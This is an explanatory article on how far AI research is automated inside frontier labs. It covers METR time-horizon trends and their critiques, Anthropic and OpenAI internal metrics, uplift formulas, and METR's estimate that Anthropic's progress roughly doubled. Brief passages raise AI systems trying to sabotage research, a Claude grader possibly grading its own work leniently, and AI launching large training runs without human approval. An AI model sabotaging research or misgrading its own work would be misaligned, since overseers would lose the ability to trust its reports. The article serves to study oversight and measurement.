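Takeoff forecasts are very sensitive to that choice. Kwa noted that in an AI Futures Project model, changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings speed up could shift the arrival of the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. The project has since moved away from this metric.

### How secure is the slope?

Critics have found several problems with the horizon estimates for individual models. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of the original tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which was where the best models of 2025 scored. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, even by accident. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the error bars are too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was obviously better.

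Kwa has conceded much of this. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, he said he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But he argues that the slope of the trend is much more certain than any single estimate. All the models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every score together, and the tasks span such a wide range of lengths that moderate timing errors hardly affect the trend.

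An independent check, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports him on this. Allowing for uncertain timings and failed human attempts never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test for one possible bias. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the growth look slower than it is. Kwa also mentions a colleague's worry that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

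A stable slope is only useful if each doubling of task length reflects roughly the same improvement in AI systems, and Nguyen and Fithian found a range where it doesn't. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a slight improvement can move a model from one end of this range to the other. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

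The flat stretch hardly affects estimates for the strongest models, whose horizons passed it long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily with length among longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises between week-long and month-long tasks, a modest improvement will lengthen horizons sharply, and the chart will look like the start of a fast takeoff. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, real acceleration could look like a plateau. They suggest publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time next to the horizons, so that readers can see where difficulty rises quickly or slowly with task length.

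### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Companies can use this kind of task for reinforcement learning, so AI may improve fastest on them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic and points out that 97 of the original 170 came from a single collection, which supplied nearly all the tasks lasting between a minute and 30 hours.

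Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This is METR's best reply, because a constant handicap would delay automation without changing the speed of takeoff. But even the messier tasks used automatic scoring, and METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

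The November update tested models on work that is harder to check, and they did badly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

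In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to estimate the gap by comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google about real research work. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. By his ratios, OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9 minutes.

The size of this gap is easy to overstate. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a model fails a quarter of tasks for such reasons, it can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. Statisticians disagree about the 80% horizon even for METR's own tasks. Moss argued that the published values were about ten times too long, while a statistician who works with METR built a similar model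 and got values twice as long as the published ones.

Naam's more serious finding for anyone who uses the chart to predict takeoff is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, AI's handicap on real work is growing, and METR's slope overstates how fast AI is approaching the ability to do research. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether the slower growth will continue.

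### Which horizon would automate research?

Nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be. METR's milestone is a month, while Moss used 125 years as a possible threshold for the Automated Coder. The two are about 10.6 doublings apart, which would take three and a half years at four months per doubling and a little over six years at seven.

It isn't even clear what such long horizons would mean. Most projects that last months involve other people, but METR's original tasks include no conversations with a manager or colleagues. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or the whole job alone. He says there is no right answer without tasks of this kind.

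A model that can complete long tasks can still have poor research taste. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make bad choices about which metrics to focus on and which information to prioritize. In November, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Kwa says METR would need to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves before it could convert a time horizon into an estimate of research speed-up. Those measurements require screen recordings or detailed logs from people at work, which can't be collected from a set of test tasks.

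## How much of AI research is already automated inside the laboratories?

AI companies can collect such records from their own staff, and Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures based on these records in 2026. AI's share of the research in these figures ranges from zero to more than 90%, depending on what the company counts and how much human help it allows.

Suppose a research project used to take 40 hours of a person's time, with 20 spent writing code, 10 running experiments, 6 analysing the results and 4 deciding what to try. AI then takes over 90% of the coding and 40% of the work on experiments. The project is 90% automated if we measure only coding, 55% if we measure the hours AI has saved, 25% if we count the activities that AI mostly does, and 0% if we measure only decisions. The person now spends 18 hours on the project and makes as many decisions as before, so deciding takes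 up 22% of their time instead of 10%.

### A common list of tasks

A fixed list of tasks at least lets everyone calculate the automated share from the same total. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that the database is far too coarse for AI research. Its closest entry is for computer and information research scientists, and the first task listed there, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost everything an AI researcher does.

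Epoch therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, models' behaviour, outside work |
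| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

Epoch split a task in two whenever AI might automate the parts at very different times. It made finer splits in work that needs research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it.

Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 ("autonomous"), AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

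The ratings are subjective, as Epoch acknowledges. A percentage of the list also gives every task the same weight, from writing a summary to choosing the next big training run. Nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress becomes self-reinforcing. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems that share information in other ways won't need to write memos. And if AI finds a way to improve itself that doesn't resemble human research, a list of human research tasks won't include it.

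### Code

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count, and AI's share of it is already high. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure, which is the leadership's estimate and also counts scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the software that credits lines to Claude misses some of them, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically.

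In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Together with the share of code attributed to Claude, the increase also suggests that AI hasn't simply replaced what people used to type. If a fifth of the new total came from sources other than Claude, that fifth would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Either the attribution software misses a lot of Claude's code, or automatically generated code has multiplied, or engineers who use Claude are also writing more code themselves.

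Much of the extra code may not be worth much. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that engineers could be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes code of very low value easy to produce. Some of the extra code is clearly useful, though. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have been done without AI, so we can't infer much from it about how much of the existing work AI had taken over.

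The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the company-wide share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the results. No comparable breakdown of the research at Google DeepMind seems to be public. Other companies use different measures, so these percentages shouldn't be used to rank them. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Microsoft's chief executive gave a share for some projects only, while Meta set targets for the share of code changes made with an agent's help and the share of engineers using AI.

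The share of code written by AI was a useful early indicator when it was 5%. At 80% or 90%, it has little room left to rise, and work has begun to pile up at other stages. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check proposed code changes before they are merged. When the company ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site.

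### Hours and money

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every eight-hour day of human work. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and notes that it counts subagents (agents started by other agents) and agents running in parallel.

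The ratio is good evidence that researchers have changed how they work, but it doesn't reliably measure how much of their work AI has taken over, because an agent-hour doesn't correspond to a fixed number of human hours. Five agents may try the same thing and four of them fail, or one may finish in ten minutes what would take a person all day. So it doesn't follow from the ratio that AI does 3.1 days' work out of every 4.1, or 76%.

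Spending has the same weakness. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices the company charges outside customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

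The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. The figure rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents.

Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels for it, and as far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. AI has replaced some of the help that colleagues used to give each other, though this is support work and not the research itself.

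### Whole tasks

A better test is whether AI can finish the tasks it is given. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally have taken two to three days.

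Another copy of Claude grades each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Claude may grade its own work too leniently. The mix of tasks also changes as people learn what the model can do, so the 76% isn't a score on a fixed test. Still, lenient grading alone can't explain a 50-point rise in six months unless the grading became much more lenient over that time.

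OpenAI sorted its researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which were probably messier than the rest.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition even if people chose its tasks and intervened often. The milestone is therefore fairly weak evidence about takeoff speed, since people who expect a slow takeoff have no reason to doubt that AI can do well-defined work under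 supervision. Reaching the company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be much harder for them to explain.

By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen specifies that they did so without human help. This suggests a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a working week on the tasks used to test models. The two aren't strictly comparable, because researchers choose what to delegate and an agent that needs one small correction fails OpenAI's test.

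Success also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Both are technical work with a fairly clear purpose, and Epoch puts them in neighbouring categories, Run and Build. AI evidently isn't automating all the engineering in research first and then all the science.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to express how much of its AI research is automated as a single number. That number is 26%, the share of work at level 4 or above on Epoch's scale in August, and it appears in the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Yang Chen (2026) reports in *Claude Already “Leads” 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D Work*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn,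 that the share was below 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

A scale with thresholds can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does not necessarily mark the start of an explosion. If a quarter of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have been enough to raise all of it to level 4. The share at level 3 or above, like the share of code, is now of little use as an indicator because it has little room left to rise. The share at level 5 has the most room.

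Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor measurements like these. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at the company in October.

### Experiments and judgement

Claude is already better than people at some experimental work, once someone has set the goal and a way to measure success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up by about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the 52x result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models that much faster. Comparing the models with each other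 and with a skilled person is more informative.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open-ended AI safety problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

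Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

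This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because they had chosen badly in all 129 cases. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time. If both sets are typical of their kind, and researchers go wrong at one decision in five, Claude would have the better idea about 29% of the time. It would have the better idea more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is also uncertain, since with 129 cases each figure could be off by about eight percentage points either way.

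OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. The September report used Epoch's categories to sort the tokens (small pieces of text that models read and write) that coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Token counts probably understate AI's role in planning, because a recommendation to abandon a project takes a few sentences, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines.

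A more direct method is to ask the people who make the decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever a company approves something important, such as a large training run or a model release. Respondents would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. But the survey would detect growth in AI's role in decisions, which the shares of code and tokens would miss. Neither company lists such a survey among the measures in its autumn publications.

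### Six measures to follow over time

The survey is one of 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues at the research group GovAI proposed in March 2026. Some concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The table covers six that measure how far automation has gone and compares them with what Anthropic and OpenAI now publish.

| Metric | Sign of more automation | How it can mislead | Anthropic | OpenAI |
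|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | AI does better on research tasks | Tests are tidier than real research | Yes | Yes |
| Staff surveys | Staff report more use and larger gains | People misjudge their own gains | Yes | Yes |
| Time allocation | People spend more time directing and checking AI | Company priorities can change too | No | Yes |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers do the same work | Hiring may continue until AI can work alone | No | No |
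| Compute use | Agents inside the company use a larger share | Efficiency and customer demand also change it | In part | In part |
| Capital share | Computing takes more of the research budget | Bigger training runs also raise it | No | In part |

Besides evaluations of AI working alone, GovAI recommends experiments that compare AI alone, people alone and the two together. If people add nothing to the AI's performance, full automation of that task is close. If the two do best together, it matters whether the person only catches the AI's mistakes or does half the work.

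Staff surveys are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. Anthropic's survey of output gains is the best known. One weakness is that people may stop reporting a gain on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job, and this problem gets worse as automation advances.

Tracking how researchers spend their time avoids relying on their memory. Software would classify what is on their screens, and the company would publish how much of the average week they spend on coding, analysis, meetings, instructing AI and checking its output. A shift from doing research to supervising it would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss any thinking researchers do away from their screens, such as on the way home, which may include some of the most valuable research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November update, has a section on how its researchers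 allocate their time and another on what they think of AI.

Headcount should eventually fall if a few people can do the work of many, but so far it is growing. Fortune (2026) reported that research and engineering staff grew by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, both from a small base, and 27% at Google DeepMind. This growth isn't evidence against automation, because, as Chan and colleagues explain, people become more valuable while AI can do only part of the work, so a company may keep hiring right up to full automation. They suggest also tracking how performance varies among researchers, because a widening gap could mean that AI is multiplying the output of those who use it best.

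The important comparison is between the compute used by AI working inside the company and the compute used by AI serving customers. If internal use grows much faster, AI is probably doing more of the research, but if both double, the company may simply have grown.

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

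Compute's share of research spending should rise as AI replaces paid human work, but it also rises when a company trains a larger model with the same staff. OpenAI's November comparison of agent use with labour costs avoids this problem by excluding training runs. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, then agent use worth $600 a day at list prices makes up 13% of the combined cost, and $7,000 a day makes up 64%. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably below list prices, so the true shares would be lower.

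Most of these metrics are lagging indicators, and the last step to full automation may hardly show up in them. Suppose AI does its part of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. When AI has taken over 90% of the original work, research goes ten times as fast, and at 95% it goes twenty times as fast. At 100%, the speed is limited by computing power instead of people. The final five percentage points matter more than all the earlier ones, although they would look like a small improvement on a chart.

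### Which activities would point to a fast takeoff?

An increase in the amount of code AI writes would be almost useless for telling a fast takeoff from a slow one, since it would happen in both. Success at complex inference code would be somewhat more informative, because AI's failures there currently take up skilled engineers' time, and better inference software lets the same chips run more agents. But people who expect a slow takeoff can accept that AI will master engineering, as long as something else then limits progress.

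The need for human checking is a better candidate for a signpost. Human review already slows Anthropic down, and OpenAI's agents need help with many of the longer tasks they complete. If agents could do a rapidly growing share of days-long tasks without intervention, and people did not later find more defects, companies could run far more agents without hiring more supervisors. Fewer interventions alone would not be enough evidence of this, because tired or overloaded people also intervene less.

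The strongest sign would be automation of Epoch's first two categories, Decide and Design. Anthropic disputes that so much depends on them. It argues that big new ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. On this view, even if Claude never develops research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before, and progress would keep accelerating.

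That is a fair argument for faster research, but the same report contains evidence that good judgment about what to pursue is becoming scarcer. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and because computing power is limited, a bad choice delays a better experiment. As research becomes easier to carry out, the queue of projects awaiting a decision will grow unless AI can choose as well as people do, in which case the queue will mostly disappear.

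The allocation of large experiments is the activity to watch most closely. A company could have AI and its senior researchers independently rank the same proposals, fund some favourites from each list, and compare the results months later. If AI's choices did at least as well, and the company then let AI start large training runs without human approval, people would no longer limit the speed of the slowest step in the process. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep a list of what their AI systems may do without such approval. Adding large training runs to that list would be more alarming than any further rise in the share of code written by AI, provided that the company did so because AI had chosen experiments well and not because a competitor was catching up.

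## How much faster does AI make the research?

Takeoff speed depends on how much sooner research results arrive. A company can hand most of its research to AI and still not get results any sooner if the AI is slow, people need a long time to check its output, or experiments have to wait for chips.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a particular kind of work, though people often forget to say which kind. Coding uplift covers writing and fixing code. Labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including reading, planning, meetings and interpreting results. The speed-up in AI progress is how much faster a company's models improve. Each is usually smaller than the one before, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and researchers are only part of what makes models better. Estimates for Anthropic alone in autumn 2026 run from 1.1 to 12, and much of that spread arises because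 the estimates measure different quantities.

### From faster coding to faster research

Amdahl's law, the idea behind one of the slow-progress models, gives the simplest link between coding uplift and labour uplift:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, *s* is the factor by which it speeds up that share, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI speeds up 60% of the work eightfold. Those 24 hours shrink to 3 and the other 16 don't change, so the week's work takes 19 hours and the researcher is about 2.1 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the work would still take 16 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work, which would have to include planning and judgement as well as code.

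Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, but people tend to do more of whatever has become quicker. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic told METR some ideas had gone untested because each one took a day or more to code. With AI, staff try far more of them. If the extra experiments teach them anything, the law understates the gain.

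Economists often handle this with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If the power for each kind of work equals its original share of the researcher's time, our researcher gets the most done by still spending 24 hours a week on the accelerated work. That produces eight times as much of it, and research output rises by a factor of 8^0.6, or about 3.5. Amdahl's law gives only 2.1 for the same AI and researcher because it assumes additional code and experiments are worthless unless everything else grows in proportion, while Cobb-Douglas gives them a positive but diminishing value.

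### From faster research to faster progress

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Faster preparation doesn't shorten the wait for a training run, as Brinsa points out, and ten quick experiments can all yield nothing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

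With the same computing power, doubling labour makes software progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour, and 10 times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the pace. The exponents are guesses, and the formula already assumes that clever researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by running smaller experiments. If some experiments only work at full scale, computing power limits progress more than the formula implies.

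Larger training runs contribute roughly half of the growth in AI capabilities and software progress contributes the rest, so doubling the pace of software progress makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Trials that became harder to run

METR measured AI's effect on coding speed directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were far weaker then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason for caution about every later survey of self-reported speedups.

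In February 2026, METR reported speed-ups of roughly 1.04 to 1.2 times after running the study again with newer tools, but it thinks these figures are probably too low. More programmers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing, so the trial was missing many of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers in the study also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Randomisation can't correct for this, because it allows a fair comparison only among the tasks that people submit, and they were withholding the ones where AI would have helped them most.

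The problem gets worse as AI improves, so this kind of trial will miss the most when uplift is highest. An AI company could require its own staff to take part, but if it believed AI had quadrupled their output, it would expect to lose three-quarters of a person's output whenever that person had to work without AI.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are much easier to run. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its staff, and the median answer was that AI had increased their output about fourfold. It is hard to know what the poll measured. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the question's wording and how long people had spent answering it. It also asked what senior figures such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan thought the true acceleration was.

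METR had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument also relied heavily on non-public material, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

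The review also found that Anthropic's reasoning had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially well before then. Uplift matters as an indicator because it can rise while people are still involved in every project.

Even honest, careful estimates of AI's effect depend on the question asked. In a METR survey of AI users published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that wouldn't have been worth the time before, such as making a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken a day. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times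 by March 2027. By that measure, uplift is growing steadily but isn't about to accelerate sharply.

### What eight times as much code implies

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the speedup without relying on opinions. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. He calculated that this would represent about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5, using the Cobb-Douglas formula) if researchers had previously spent half their time coding and AI helped them with nothing else.

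His result hardly changes under different assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. The table applies his formulas to three cases. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and a value of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
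|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers who finish their coding quickly will move on to something else. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extraordinarily fast, which would also free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller coding speedup is enough to produce the same increase. The implied speedup of the research as a whole is therefore nearly the same in both cases. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, sensible researchers would never even double their code output. Anthropic's eightfold figure rules out that extreme case, provided that its researchers are sensible and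 the code is worth having.

That last condition is the weakest part of the estimate. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4 times and the labour uplift drops to 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's objected that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it might have very little value, which by the same formula would lower the labour uplift to about 1.6. People may also write more code simply because it has become more fun.

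Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and he stressed that others at METR disagreed. Greenblatt's formula converts a labour uplift of 2.8 into software progress about 1.8 times as fast. On these estimates, an eightfold increase in code was compatible with Anthropic's April statement that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Evaluators spent eleven weeks examining the company's records, and they started with how fast the models were improving rather than inferring progress from lines of code or from how productive people felt. Their result is still very uncertain, but it should replace the older estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up.

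Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR is funded by donations. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models.

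Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, dating each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

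Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Newer unreleased models make this much harder to believe, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and according to METR, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny summarizes METR's two explanations: the analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have understated the earlier ones,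 or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of questions hard enough to separate the best models.

The benchmarks alone therefore support a speed-up, but they do little to distinguish a factor of 1.4 from a factor of 2. METR's confidence in the higher figure comes partly from other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing this material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic,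 and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thought other factors had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

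*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR was much more confident about this than about what did cause it. Ruling out compute growth removes the most obvious rival explanation, since larger training runs improve models without automated research.

Hiring is another possible explanation for the faster pace, and one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's technical workforce has been growing very quickly, but it was already growing before October 2025. Growth at a constant rate would help maintain the old pace, so hiring could explain a faster one only if it sped up or the new people were unusually good.

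Tadepalli raises a better objection, that some of the acceleration may come from researchers having more computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because they have more ideas worth testing. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles software progress, while doubling labour alone increases it only 1.46-fold. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

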